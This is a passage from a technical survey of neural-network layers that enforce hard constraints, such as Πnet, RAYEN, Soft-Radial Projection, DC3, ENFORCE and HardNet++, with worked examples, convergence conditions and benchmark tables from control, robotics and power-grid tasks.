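An output y is feasible exactly when the pair (y, Cy) lies in both sets. To find the feasible point nearest to the raw output, Πnet keeps a working pair s and repeats three steps:

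1. Project s onto 𝒜 to get z.
2. Compute 2z − s, the reflection of s in 𝒜. Replace its y part with (2z_y − s_y + 2σy_raw)/(1 + 2σ), which pulls it towards the raw output, and clip its v part to the box. Call the result t.
3. Add ω(t − z) to s.

The constant σ > 0 sets the strength of the pull, and ω, between 0 and 2, sets the step size. This iteration is the Douglas–Rachford algorithm. If some point strictly satisfies the constraints, z and t converge to the same pair, whose y part is the orthogonal projection.

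For the one-variable problem with the limit z ≤ 1 and the proposal 1.2, using σ = ½, ω = 1 and s starting at zero, the algorithm gives successive z values of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.825, 0.95, 0.994, 1.006, 1.008 and 1.006, which then settle towards 1. The interior-point method approached the limit from below, but this algorithm overshoots it slightly before converging, so a layer that stopped at the eighth step would return an output just above the limit. Equalities hold at every step because z always lies in 𝒜.

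The backward pass uses implicit differentiation, as OptNet does, but it differentiates the iteration and not the KKT conditions. Once the algorithm has converged, s satisfies s = Φ(s, y_raw), where Φ stands for one round of the three steps. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to s, Πnet solves

(I − ∂Φ/∂s)ᵀξ = g

and obtains the gradient for the raw output as ξᵀ ∂Φ/∂y_raw. It never builds the matrix on the left. An iterative linear solver finds ξ from matrix–vector products alone, and each of its steps costs about as much as one forward round.

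Grontas and colleagues tested Πnet on the same kind of problem as Min and Azizan, first with 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, and then with ten times as many of each. They compared it with DC3, IPOPT and a projection layer built from JAXopt, a library that runs a general QP solver on the GPU. These are the median times to solve one test problem and a batch of 1,024:

| Method | 100 variables, one problem | 100 variables, batch | 1,000 variables, one problem | 1,000 variables, batch |
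|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | 33 ms | 42 s | 10 s | 3 hours |
| JAXopt layer | 13 ms | 0.14 s | 58 ms | 19 s |
| DC3 | 1.9 ms | 2.0 ms | 1.6 ms | 25 ms |
| Πnet | 5.6 ms | 13 ms | 6.3 ms | 0.28 s |

Grontas and colleagues counted an answer as good if it violated no constraint by more than 10⁻³ and its cost was within 5% of the solver's. Πnet met this standard on the vast majority of problems. DC3 was faster, but on the larger problems its violations and costs were too high to be useful, even after the researchers retuned it to stop its training from diverging. The JAXopt layer was more accurate than DC3 but needed about 14 hours of training on the larger problems. On the smaller problems, Πnet trained in 28 seconds on a CPU and 4 on a GPU, while CVXPYlayers took about ten minutes for the same number of passes.

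These speedups depend on the problem being hard for an ordinary solver. On a version with a convex objective and 100 variables, OSQP, a standard QP solver, took 1.9 milliseconds for one problem, or 0.6 when it reused calculations from earlier problems, while Πnet took 5.5. With 1,000 variables, Πnet was about ten times faster than OSQP, even when OSQP reused calculations. Replacing a machine's solver with Πnet would therefore not make it faster if it solves one small convex problem at a time.

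A motion-planning demonstration shows how much depends on which constraints are included. Πnet planned paths for up to 15 vehicles, keeping each one's position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) within limits, and handled about 9,000 variables and constraints in longer plans. But the constraints treated each vehicle separately, so nothing in the layer prevented two vehicles from colliding. Grontas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work because requiring vehicles to stay apart is a non-convex constraint.

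### Shrinking towards an interior point

A layer that is given a point well inside the feasible set does not need to search for the nearest feasible point. *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) computes such a point, z₀, before training by solving a convex problem that maximizes the smallest margin to any constraint, up to a cap. The network outputs a step from z₀. If the step ends inside the feasible set, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer shortens the step, without changing its direction, so that it ends on the boundary.

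The permitted length has a closed form. Along a unit direction d, the distance from z₀ to the boundary of a linear constraint aᵢᵀz ≤ bᵢ is (bᵢ − aᵢᵀz₀)/(aᵢᵀd) if aᵢᵀd is positive. Otherwise, the ray never meets that boundary. The permitted length is the smallest of these distances. For the rounded limit on a tyre's grip, the distance comes from a quadratic equation. RAYEN also accepts linear matrix inequalities, which require a matrix built from the outputs to have no negative eigenvalues, and finds the distance by computing one eigenvalue.

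In the two-constraint example, suppose z₀ = (−1, 0). The step from z₀ to the raw output (2, −1) is (3, −1), and it reaches the boundary y₁ = 0 after a third of its length, at (0, −⅓). With z₀ = (−1, −3), the same raw output would be corrected to about (0, −2.33). The choice of interior point therefore affects every corrected output, even though any interior point gives the same guarantee.

RAYEN handles equalities by expressing the outputs in coordinates where the equalities always hold. Some other constraints can also be built in this way, so the outputs need no correction. For example, *SLP-ProbHard* (Bekele and D'Oria, 2026) adds up non-negative increments to predict river flows that must not decrease from one level to the next.

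RAYEN's ray calculation is very fast. Tordesillas and colleagues trained a network to plan trajectories through a corridor of free space, a problem with 45 variables, 15 equalities, 1,072 linear inequalities and 72 quadratic ones. In a batch of 512, RAYEN took about 5 microseconds per trajectory. Orthogonal projection with CVXPYlayers took about 10,000 microseconds, and Gurobi took about 7,400 microseconds to solve the planning problem itself. RAYEN's trajectories violated no constraints, and their objective values were 1.4% higher than Gurobi's optimal ones, or 1.6% higher on inputs outside the training distribution.

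Tordesillas and colleagues also tested RAYEN on ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Its motors have limits on each joint's torque, on the total current (because of a fuse), on the current in each leg (because of a connector) and on the total heat. The last three limits each depend on several joints, so clipping each torque separately can't enforce them. A network produced target joint positions 50 times a second, and a faster loop converted them into torques and passed those through RAYEN 400 times a second. The robot exceeded all four kinds of limit without RAYEN and stayed within them with it, both in simulation and on the real machine.

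Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change what happens at the boundary. RAYEN maps every infeasible point on a ray to the same boundary point, so making the raw step longer or shorter has no effect on the output, and training receives no signal about its length. Soft-Radial Projection first finds the point q that RAYEN's rule would return for the raw output y, then pulls it back towards z₀:

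p(y) = z₀ + r(‖y − z₀‖²)(q − z₀)

The factor r rises smoothly from a small positive number towards 1, without reaching it, as the raw output moves away from z₀. One suggested choice is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ). With ε = 0.1, λ = 1 and z₀ = (−1, 0), the raw output (2, −1) has ρ = 10 and r ≈ 0.92, which gives about (−0.08, −0.31). A raw output further along the same ray ends closer to the boundary, so different raw outputs always give different results.

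However, the layer also moves outputs that were already feasible. With the same settings, (−0.5, 0) becomes (−0.86, 0). Schneider and Kuhn therefore recommend the layer for training a network from the start, not for correcting one that already works. Its outputs can approach the boundary but never reach it, which matters when the best output lies there. On a portfolio problem with 11 assets and a cap on each, the layer took 0.76 milliseconds, close to RAYEN's 0.68, while orthogonal projection took 5.8.

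### An interior point for every input

RAYEN computes its interior point once, so it requires a feasible set that doesn't change with the input. This matters less for simple limits. Driving straight ahead satisfies the curvature limit ±3/v² at every speed, so the same interior point would always work and only the distances to the boundary would need updating. But a corridor between moving vehicles has no point that always stays inside it, and finding a new one for each input would require the solver that ray methods avoid.

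*Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (Constante Flores, Chen and Li, 2025) replaces the fixed point with a linear function of the input. This "safe network" is a single matrix F whose output Fx must satisfy every constraint for every input x in a known bounded region. For example, if two generators can each supply up to 1 unit and must together meet a demand between 0.6 and 1.4, splitting the demand equally is a linear rule that always works. For larger problems, a linear program finds F before deployment by maximising the smallest margin over the whole region. If the coefficients of the constraints, and not only their limits, depend on the input, the method needs a semidefinite program, which takes more computation.

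A separate task network, which can have any architecture, learns to make good predictions. The method first projects its output onto the equalities, then mixes it with the safe output:

output = (1 − α) · task + α · safe

The weight α is the smallest that makes the mixture feasible. Let sᵢ be the amount by which an output is within limit i, negative if it exceeds the limit. For each limit that the task output breaks, the required weight is −sᵢ(task)/(sᵢ(safe) − sᵢ(task)), and α is the largest of these. In the running example, if the safe output is (−1, 0) and the task output is (2, −1), then for the limit y₁ ≤ 0, s is 1 for the safe output and −2 for the task output. The required weight is ⅔ and the mixture is (0, −⅓). RAYEN gives the same result because both methods move along the line between the same two points.

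Constante Flores and colleagues applied the method to electricity grids of up to 200 nodes. The largest problem had 1,527 outputs, 452 equalities and 1,044 inequalities. The network's schedules violated no constraints and cost 1.0% more than the optimum on average, while the safe rule alone cost 11.5% more. The network took 2.5 milliseconds per problem, compared with 5.5 for Gurobi. On the smallest grid, Gurobi was faster, taking 0.6 milliseconds compared with the network's 2.1.

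The guarantee covers only the region of inputs used to compute F. In the grid experiments, this region covered demands within 10% to 40% of their usual values, depending on the grid. A demand outside the region could make the safe output infeasible, and mixing in more of that output would then not help. The method also can't start if no linear rule finds a feasible output for every input, even if each input has one.

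### Comparing the layers

The table compares the six layers, where m is the number of constraints. "Exact" means exact up to rounding error. The last column shows the result of applying each layer to the raw output (2, −1) under y₁ ≤ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, with (−1, 0) as the interior or safe point and w = 0 for CAffNet.

| Layer | Constraints | Can they depend on the input? | Exact or in the limit | Main cost per output | (2, −1) becomes |
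|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet-Aff | Linear, with full row rank | Yes | Exact | One linear system | (0, 1) |
| CAffNet | Linear, any number | Yes | Exact | Up to 2ᵐ − 1 small projections | (0, −1) |
| Πnet | Convex, split into two simple sets | Yes | Equalities exact, inequalities in the limit | Many rounds of matrix products and clipping | (0, −1) |
| RAYEN | Linear, quadratic, cone and matrix inequalities | No | Exact | One distance per constraint | (0, −0.33) |
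| Soft-Radial Projection | Convex | Yes, with a new interior point when needed | Exact, strictly inside | One distance per constraint, or a one-dimensional search | (−0.08, −0.31) |
| Decision rules | Linear | Yes, within a known region | Exact within that region | Two network outputs and one mixing weight | (0, −0.33) |

For a car, computation time is rarely the deciding factor in choosing a layer. With two commands and a dozen linear limits, CAffNet would have only 78 subsets to try, and OSQP solves far larger problems in less than a millisecond. It matters more that the limits change with the car's speed and traffic, so the feasible set cannot be fixed in advance, and that the layers produce different commands. Orthogonal projection leaves the second output in the table at −1, while HardNet-Aff raises it to 1. If that output were an acceleration, the car would brake under orthogonal projection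 and speed up under HardNet-Aff, although both commands satisfy the limits.

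## Outputs on curved surfaces and under nonlinear physical laws

The layers in the previous section need convex sets, but many physical laws define nonconvex ones. A drone's orientation, the joint positions of a robot arm and the voltages in a power grid all satisfy nonlinear equations, whose solutions usually form a curved surface. Such a surface is not convex, because the straight line between two of its points leaves it. Constraint layers for curved sets exist, but their guarantees depend on more conditions.

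### Manifolds and reach

A manifold is a set that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. The unit sphere, which contains all points at distance 1 from the origin, is a two-dimensional manifold. Each point on it represents a direction, such as the direction a camera faces. The rotations of three-dimensional space form another manifold, written SO(3). Each rotation is a 3×3 matrix R with RᵀR = I and determinant 1. The first condition makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1, and the second excludes mirror images.

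Projecting a point z onto the unit sphere only requires dividing it by its length, z/‖z‖. This fails at the centre, where every point of the sphere is equally near. Close to the centre, the nearest point is unique, but a small change in z can move it across the sphere. For example, (0, 0, 0.001) projects to the north pole and (0, 0, −0.001) to the south pole.

The reach of a set is the largest distance from the set within which every point has a unique nearest point in the set. The unit sphere has reach 1, and a closed convex set has infinite reach. The set of commands that steer left or right of a fallen branch has a reach of at most half the width of the gap between the left and right commands, because a command in the middle of the gap is equally near to both sides.

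*Geometry-Preserving Neural Architectures on Manifolds with Boundary* (Elamvazhuthi, Biswal and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the raw output is within ε of the correct output for every input, and ε is smaller than the set's reach, then the projected output is within 2ε of the correct output. The correct output is in the set, so projection moves the raw output by at most ε, and the two distances add up to at most 2ε. Projection onto a curved set can make an output less accurate, whereas projection onto a convex set never moves it further from a correct output in the set.

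A similar result holds for any closed set, even one with zero reach. The points without a unique nearest point in the set have zero volume, so an arbitrarily small shift of the raw outputs avoids them for almost all inputs. But this version bounds only the average error, so it only weakly supports a safety claim.

### The nearest rotation

Suppose a network estimates a drone's orientation and returns nine numbers, written here with semicolons between the rows:

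M = [0.9, −0.5, 0; 0.7, 0.7, 0; 0, 0, 1.1]

The columns of this matrix M have lengths of about 1.14, 0.86 and 1.1 rather than 1, so it is not a rotation. The usual way to find the nearest rotation is the singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the factors by which M stretches space, from largest to smallest. Replacing every factor with 1 gives UVᵀ, which is the nearest rotation unless its determinant is −1. In that case UVᵀ includes a reflection, and the last factor is set to −1 instead.

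M acts separately on the third axis, so here the nearest rotation turns space about that axis and a shorter calculation is enough. The cosine of the angle is proportional to M₁₁ + M₂₂ = 1.6 and the sine to M₂₁ − M₁₂ = 1.2. Dividing both by √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2 gives 0.8 and 0.6, an angle of about 37°:

R = [0.8, −0.6, 0; 0.6, 0.8, 0; 0, 0, 1]

*Manifold-Stable Flow Matching* (Nazerian, Zhao and Pezeshki, 2026) gives a formula that confirms the result. A change D to the matrix R is at right angles to the surface of rotations, SO(3), exactly when RᵀD is symmetric. Here D = M − R, and RᵀD = [0.14, 0.02, 0; 0.02, −0.14, 0; 0, 0, 0.1], which is symmetric. The length of D (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 0.22, which is less than SO(3)'s reach of √2, so no other rotation is as near to M.

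The matrix with 1, 0, 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere lies √2 from the surface. Every rotation about the first axis is equally near to it, and it is the average of those rotations. A network trained on squared error tends towards the average of the plausible answers, so it could output something like this matrix for a photograph of a plain bottle, which shows the bottle's axis but not how far the bottle has turned around it. The layer would still return a valid rotation, but the angle around that axis would be essentially arbitrary. The problem would not be visible from the final output alone, but recording how far the layer moved the raw output would expose it.

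### Projecting once or at every layer

A network can project only its final output onto the manifold, or it can keep every hidden state there too. In the second design, each layer takes a step from the current point x and projects the result back, x ← P(x + Δt·f(x)). This requires one projection per layer but doesn't make the final output satisfy the constraint any more exactly than a single projection at the end.

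Elamvazhuthi and colleagues also find that projecting once can give the stronger approximation guarantee. They analyse the second design in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, on manifolds of two or more dimensions. Such a network can match any reasonable map from the manifold to itself as closely as one likes on average, but not always at every input. It moves each input smoothly along the surface to its output, so it can represent only maps reached by gradually deforming the map that leaves every point in place. The map that sends each point of the sphere to the opposite point can't be reached this way, so any such network trained on it returns, for at least one input, the point opposite the correct answer.

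Replacing the projection with another map, such as the exponential map, doesn't necessarily help. With the exponential map, the network outputs a direction and a distance, and the final layer computes the point reached by moving that far along the surface from a fixed starting point. Unlike division by length, the exponential map is defined for every network output, but on the sphere a network with this final layer cannot closely match even the identity map, which returns each input unchanged.

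Some evidence suggests that staying near the manifold while generating an output helps in practice. Flow matching generates an output by starting from random noise and following a learned velocity for one unit of time. In Nazerian and colleagues' version, the network controls only the motion along the manifold, while a fixed formula pulls the state towards the manifold, more and more strongly as the end approaches. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that places a square nut over a peg. The deviation from valid rotations fell from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and the success rate rose from 60% to 72%. Both versions applied the same final projection, so the improvement can't come from valid rotations replacing invalid ones. This was one comparison with deliberately small networks. The remaining deviation depends on how close to the end the program stops.

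### Systems that evolve in time

Intermediate states matter more when they are also predictions, such as the positions of a machine at successive moments. In a neural differential equation, a network f gives the rate of change of a state u, du/dt = f(u), and a numerical solver uses this rate to compute later states from a starting state. Small errors accumulate, so a pendulum's arm may slowly stretch in the predictions.

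White, Büttner and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Neural Differential Equations for Learning Constrained Dynamics*, remove the part of the motion that leaves the surface. If the constraint is g(u) = 0 and G is the matrix of its derivatives at u, the projected velocity is

v − Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹Gv, where v = f(u).

For a pendulum one metre long with its pivot at the origin, g = x² + y² − 1. At (1, 0), G is (2, 0). If the network outputs the velocity (0.5, 2), the formula removes the 0.5 component, which would stretch the arm, and leaves (0, 2).

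The rate of change of g is G times the projected velocity, which is always zero. An exact solution that starts on the surface therefore stays on it, provided the constraints are independent (G has full row rank). If the starting measurement is slightly off the surface, the projection leaves the initial error in g unchanged.

A numerical solver weakens the guarantee because it moves in finite steps. The simplest solver follows the velocity in a straight line during each step. At 2 m/s, a step of 0.1 seconds takes the pendulum from (1, 0) to (1, 0.2), which stretches its arm from 1 metre to 1.02 metres. If the speed stays the same, the arm reaches 1.18 metres after one second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it reaches only 1.02 metres in that time. White and colleagues measured constraint errors close to the computer's rounding error on two test systems, but those errors depend on the accuracy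 of their solver as well as on the projection.

Projecting the state itself back onto the surface after each step would stop the drift. For spheres and rotations, another method takes steps that never leave the surface. In *Learning on Manifolds*, Elamvazhuthi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compute each step with a matrix exponential, which multiplies the state by a rotation matrix. The pendulum would turn by 0.2 radians and arrive at (cos 0.2, sin 0.2), exactly one metre from the pivot. A step of any size would preserve that distance.

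An older approach, the stabilised differential equation, adds a term that pushes the state back towards g = 0. This can correct a starting state that violates the constraints, but a strong push forces the solver to take tiny steps. White and colleagues compared the methods on a 14-node power grid with 28 voltage variables and 18 power constraints. Solving the projected equation took 67 milliseconds, compared with 36 for the unconstrained one and 245 for a strongly stabilised one. The projected equation also satisfied the constraints far more accurately than any stabilised version.

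All the models predicted the grid's voltages about equally well on ordinary test runs, so satisfying the constraints did little for short-term accuracy. In runs of 500 seconds, fifty times longer than the training examples, the unconstrained model eventually predicted that consumers were generating power. The projected model kept their consumption constant and settled almost exactly at the grid's correct operating point.

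### Completing equations and correcting inequalities

Projected differential equations handle only equalities, and few surfaces have a formula like the one for rotations. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) handles nonlinear equalities and inequalities together. The network outputs some of the variables, and the rest are computed from the equalities, either by a formula or by a numerical solver. The method then reduces any inequality violations by taking gradient steps on the sum of their squares. When a solver is used, implicit differentiation provides the gradients through it.

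Suppose the constraints are y₂ = y₁² and y₂ ≤ 1. If the network outputs y₁ = 1.2, completion sets y₂ to 1.44, which is 0.44 too high. With a suitable step size, the first correction lowers y₁ to 1.1 and moves y₂ along the curve's tangent at y₁ = 1.2. The tangent's slope is 2.4, so y₂ falls by 0.24 to 1.20, but y₁² is now 1.21. Because correction steps follow the tangent, they keep linear equalities exact but can violate nonlinear ones unless the program completes the variables again afterwards.

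Donti and colleagues state that the corrections always converge for linear constraints. For nonlinear constraints, they rely on the corrections starting close to a feasible point, and they add a penalty for violations to the training loss to encourage this. The penalty is essential even when the constraints are linear. In a test with 50 equalities and 50 inequalities, the worst inequality violation without the penalty was still about 24 after ten correction steps.

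DC3's main nonlinear test was AC optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs and voltages that meet demand at the lowest cost. The equations are nonlinear because power depends on products of voltages. On a 57-node grid, DC3 was about ten times faster than a conventional solver, with an average cost of 3.82 compared with the solver's 3.81. Its worst constraint violations averaged 0.00 to two decimal places, while an ordinary network trained with penalties had worst equality violations averaging 0.19.

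Some violations are too small to appear in the rounded figures. In 3 of the 100 test cases, DC3's cost was up to 5.5% below the solver's optimum, which Donti and colleagues attribute to slight constraint violations. Even without corrections, the worst inequality violation was only 0.01, so the test provides good evidence for completing the equalities but little about correcting difficult inequalities.

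### Repeated linearisation

A different approach replaces each curved constraint with its tangent at the current output, projects onto that flat approximation, and repeats. In Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025), in *ENFORCE*, the update for equalities c(y) = 0 is

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹c(y),

where J contains the derivatives of c at y. The layer stops when the violation falls below a chosen tolerance or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

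For the unit circle, c(y) = y₁² + y₂² − 1, a raw output of (1.2, 0) moves along the first axis to 1.017, then 1.0001, then 1.00000001. A raw output of (0.1, 0) jumps to 5.05, then moves back through 2.62, 1.50 and 1.08. At the centre, J is zero, so the update is undefined. Almost every starting point eventually reaches the circle, but convergence isn't guaranteed for other surfaces.

The convergence theorem for ENFORCE is local. It shows that the violation shrinks towards zero if the raw output starts sufficiently close to a feasible point, and if the constraints are twice continuously differentiable near that point and have linearly independent derivatives there. The final output is generally not the nearest feasible point, because each round finds the nearest point on a new flat approximation of the constraint surface. A round can move the output away from the correct answer, so during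 training the layer is active only when the projection improves the prediction.

ENFORCE handles inequalities by adding a multiplier λ for each one and rewriting the complementary slackness condition as an equation. It uses √(a² + b²) − a − b = 0, which holds exactly when a and b are both non-negative and at least one of them is zero. Setting a to the multiplier and b to the inequality's remaining margin expresses the whole condition, so the layer can treat it like any other equality.

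Lastrucci and Schweidtmann tested ENFORCE on optimisation problems with 200 variables and 150 quadratic equalities. An ordinary network violated the equalities by up to about 497 and a network trained with penalties by up to 79, while ENFORCE's violations were 0.00 to two decimal places. ENFORCE took 0.14 seconds for a batch of 833 problems, while a conventional solver took 3.4 seconds, and its objective values were within 6% of the solver's. On a problem of blending streams with different sulphur contents, which also has nonlinear inequalities, all of ENFORCE's violations were below 10⁻⁷.

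HardNet++, from Goertzen and colleagues, handles equalities and inequalities without extra variables. It applies the HardNet-Aff correction to the linearised constraints but adds a damping constant ε:

y ← y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹r(y)

Here r(y) lists the violations, with zero for each constraint that y already satisfies. Without damping, the output moves parallel to the boundaries of the satisfied constraints. If those boundaries curve, it can get stuck outside the feasible set. Damping allows some movement across them. It also makes the matrix invertible for any number of constraints, so the rank condition of HardNet-Aff is no longer needed.

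Goertzen and colleagues prove that the total squared violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round if a feasible point exists and the following conditions hold:

- The constraints change at a bounded rate, and the gradient of V, half the sum of squared violations, changes by at most L times the distance moved.
- The gradient of V is never small where V is large. Formally, ½‖∇V‖² ≥ μV for some μ > 0, which is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.
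- The damping constant ε is greater than L/2.

The second condition is hard to guarantee around obstacles. A constraint that keeps a vehicle outside an ellipse has zero derivative at the ellipse's centre. If a plan passes exactly through that point and satisfies every other constraint there, the layer has no direction in which to move it.

The experiment includes such an obstacle. As in the drone controller that plans ahead, a network planned ten steps, this time for a simulated wheeled vehicle. Each plan had 50 variables, 30 equality constraints from the vehicle's motion and 50 inequality constraints. HardNet++ ran 500 rounds for each plan. The table gives the results over 100 starting positions.

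| Measure | HardNet++ | DC3 | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the optimum | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Worst violation of the equations of motion | 0.058 | 0.0 | 0.209 |
| Worst violation of the command limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Worst violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced the best plans and the smallest inequality violations. At worst, its plans put the vehicle 0.003 to 0.004 units inside an elliptical obstacle at least two units across, and planning around a slightly larger ellipse would correct this. Its plans also violate the equations of motion, which is a bigger problem because a vehicle cannot follow a plan that is impossible under its own model. DC3 had no such error because it computes the motion from the commands, but its plans cut further into the obstacle.

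The convergence theorem doesn't cover this experiment. Each intermediate position appears in two equations of motion, so L is at least 2 and the theorem requires ε to be greater than 1, but Goertzen and colleagues used 0.3. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the layer can still converge, and the small average violations suggest that it usually came close. However, the evidence for this setting consists of measurements on 100 cases.

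### Exact, approximate and reduced violations

Only the methods with a special formula satisfy a nonlinear constraint exactly, apart from rounding error.

| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Division by length | Exact | The raw output is not zero |
| Nearest rotation | Exact | None, but the rotation may be arbitrary if several are equally near |
| Matrix-exponential steps | Exact | The starting state is on the sphere or is a rotation |
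| Projected differential equation | Exact in continuous time, then limited by the solver | Exact starting state and independent constraints |
| ENFORCE | Any chosen tolerance | Raw output near a feasible point, with smooth and independent constraints |
| HardNet++ | Any chosen tolerance | A feasible point, the gradient conditions and enough damping |
| DC3 with nonlinear inequalities | Smaller violations only | No convergence guarantee |

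A program can quickly check any finished output by substituting it into the constraints, so a designer doesn't have to rely on a convergence theorem alone. The machine still needs another safe command for when the check fails. Failures are probably more common on inputs unlike the training data, because ENFORCE and DC3 depend on a raw output that is already nearly feasible, and a network is least likely to produce one on those inputs. The layers for convex sets avoid this problem because they can correct a raw output from any distance.

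## What a constraint layer costs in accuracy and training

Besides enforcing the constraints, a practical layer must leave the network able to represent a good function, and training must be able to find that function. A layer that returned the same feasible point for every input, for example, would never violate a constraint but would be useless. The common layers for convex sets provably leave the network able to represent good functions. Finding one by training is harder, because projection can erase the gradient that training depends on.

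### What a constrained network can represent

Min and Azizan prove a universal approximation theorem for HardNet-Aff, their layer for constraints of the form l(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ u(x). The layer requires that every input have a feasible output and that A(x) have full row rank. The theorem also assumes that the inputs come from a closed and bounded region and that A(x) changes continuously with x.

The theorem states that if plain networks can approximate every function in some class, such as the continuous functions, as closely as one likes, then networks ending in HardNet-Aff can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the constraints.

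The proof shows that the layer can enlarge the network's error only by a bounded factor. Let f be the target function and N the plain network. Since f satisfies every constraint, N can violate one only by as much as its constrained quantity differs from that of f. The violations therefore have a total length of at most ‖A‖ · ‖f − N‖, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The layer multiplies the violations by A⁺ to get its correction. Bounding the corrections for lower and upper limits separately, and adding the original error, gives

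‖f − P(N)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖f − N‖.

By continuity, the factor in brackets has a maximum value K over the input region. If the plain network is within ε/K of the target, the constrained network is within ε of it.

K can be large. It is about 41 for the nearly parallel limits that made HardNet-Aff turn (2, −1) into (0, 19). If the correct output is (0, −1), the layer increases the error from 2 to 20. The theorem still holds, but the plain network has to be much more accurate to compensate.

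Orthogonal projection onto a convex set never moves an output further from a correct one, so it multiplies the error by at most 1. Min and Azizan's theorem for this case needs neither the rank condition nor continuity. It applies to average error and to ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z). A network with ten inputs and two outputs needs 11 units per layer if it can have as many layers as necessary. *End-to-End Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (Rychener, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) gives a more general version. If a layer's output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, an error of ε before the layer becomes at most Lε after it.

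These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not how many layers or training examples a task needs, or whether gradient descent will find the weights. They also cover only targets that satisfy the constraints, so they don't apply if a badly chosen limit forbids the best action.

In experiments, the loss of accuracy can be small. HardNet-Aff was far more accurate than a plain network on the function-fitting task with forbidden regions when the training points covered only part of the range. When Min and Azizan spread the points over the whole range, the mean squared error was 0.06 with the layer and 0.04 without it, though the plain network's largest constraint violation still averaged 0.73. Training took 5.5 seconds with the layer and 2.1 seconds without it.

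### How projection erases the training signal

Suppose the feasible set is the unit disc, the target is (0, 0.5) and the network's raw output is (0, 3). Orthogonal projection divides the raw output by its length and returns (0, 1). If the loss is the squared distance from the projected output to the target, it is 0.25. Moving the raw output to (0, 2) or (0, 1.1) would bring it closer to the target, but the projected output and the loss would not change. The loss starts to fall only when the raw output enters the disc.

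The derivatives show the same thing. At (0, 3), a small sideways change in the raw output moves the projected output a third as far, while a small change towards or away from the disc doesn't move it at all. The loss would fall if the projected output moved straight down, but the projection blocks movement in that direction. The gradient for the raw output is therefore zero, and training on this example stops.

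A raw output of (3, 0) receives only a sideways gradient, so gradient descent moves it around the disc towards the top. Each step is at right angles to the line from the disc's centre to the raw output, so it can only increase the distance from the disc. The raw output ends up above the disc, where the gradient vanishes. Rychener and colleagues, who use this disc as their example, call the effect the gradient projection phenomenon and show that it also affects optimisation layers. If the raw output starts inside the disc, training reaches the target without difficulty.

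Rychener and colleagues also tested a more realistic task, scheduling six generators alongside a wind farm using historical wind data. With perfect knowledge of the wind, the average cost was 60.69. Networks that kept each generator within its capacity using a scaled sigmoid had average costs between 66.57 and 77.06, depending on their inputs and how often new data arrived. Networks with an optimisation layer had average costs between 71.33 and 72.60. In four of the six settings their average was 72.60, with almost no variation between runs, which suggests that they had learned to ignore their inputs. Rychener and colleagues again suspect the vanishing gradient. However, the sigmoid networks produced the schedule directly, while the others forecast the wind and then optimised the schedule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

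For HardNet-Aff, Min and Azizan show that the gradient is zero exactly when the direction in which the loss changes fastest is a combination of the vectors perpendicular to the violated constraints' boundaries. They argue that this is rare in practice because a network trains on many examples at once, and the examples share weights.

They illustrate their argument with a small test. They trained a network by gradient descent for 100 steps. It had two outputs, and the second could not exceed 0.9. With a single example and a learning rate of 0.01, training got stuck on the boundary of the feasible set, even though the target was inside it. Adding a second example got training unstuck, because the changes that improved one output also moved the other. Raising the learning rate to 0.1 also worked, even with the single example. The test shows that the problem is avoidable, but it is weak evidence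 about large networks, where many examples could be outside the feasible set at once.

Min and Azizan also suggest a warm start, training without the layer at first and penalising violations. In the disc example, the loss would then compare (0, 3) directly with (0, 0.5), so the gradient would point inwards. They used a warm start for the first 100 passes through the data in their optimisation problem with 100 outputs.

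### Keeping a gradient outside the feasible set

Soft-Radial Projection changes the layer instead, using the factor r to pull outputs from the boundary towards an interior point. With the centre of the disc as the interior point and the same r as before (ε = 0.1 and λ = 1), the raw output (0, 3) becomes (0, 0.91) and (0, 2) becomes (0, 0.82). Moving the raw output inwards now reduces the loss from about 0.17 to 0.10, and the layer's output reaches the target when the raw output is about (0, 0.95).

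Schneider and Kuhn prove that this map never sends two raw outputs to the same point and that its matrix of derivatives is invertible wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere. At such points, the gradient with respect to the raw output is zero only if the loss has zero gradient at the feasible output. If the loss is convex, no other feasible output then has a lower loss. They also prove a universal approximation theorem, which covers targets on the boundary because a network can approximate a slightly shrunken copy of the target.

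The gradient can still become very small. At (0, 3), a small inward change in the raw output moves the final output 0.054 times as far, and at (0, 30) only about 0.00007 times as far. Schneider and Kuhn prove that, for every permitted choice of r, the gradient can be tiny far from the feasible set while the loss is still well above its minimum. Their remedy therefore works best if the raw outputs stay fairly close to the feasible set.

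The layer was tested on dividing money among assets and on distributing taxis among 150 zones of New York. The portfolio score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. The taxi score is the share of demand served, with each zone limited to either 10% or 2% of the fleet. Every figure is an average over five runs, and higher is better.

| Layer | 11 global funds | 50 stocks | 11 sectors | Taxis, 10% limit | Taxis, 2% limit |
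|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| DC3 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
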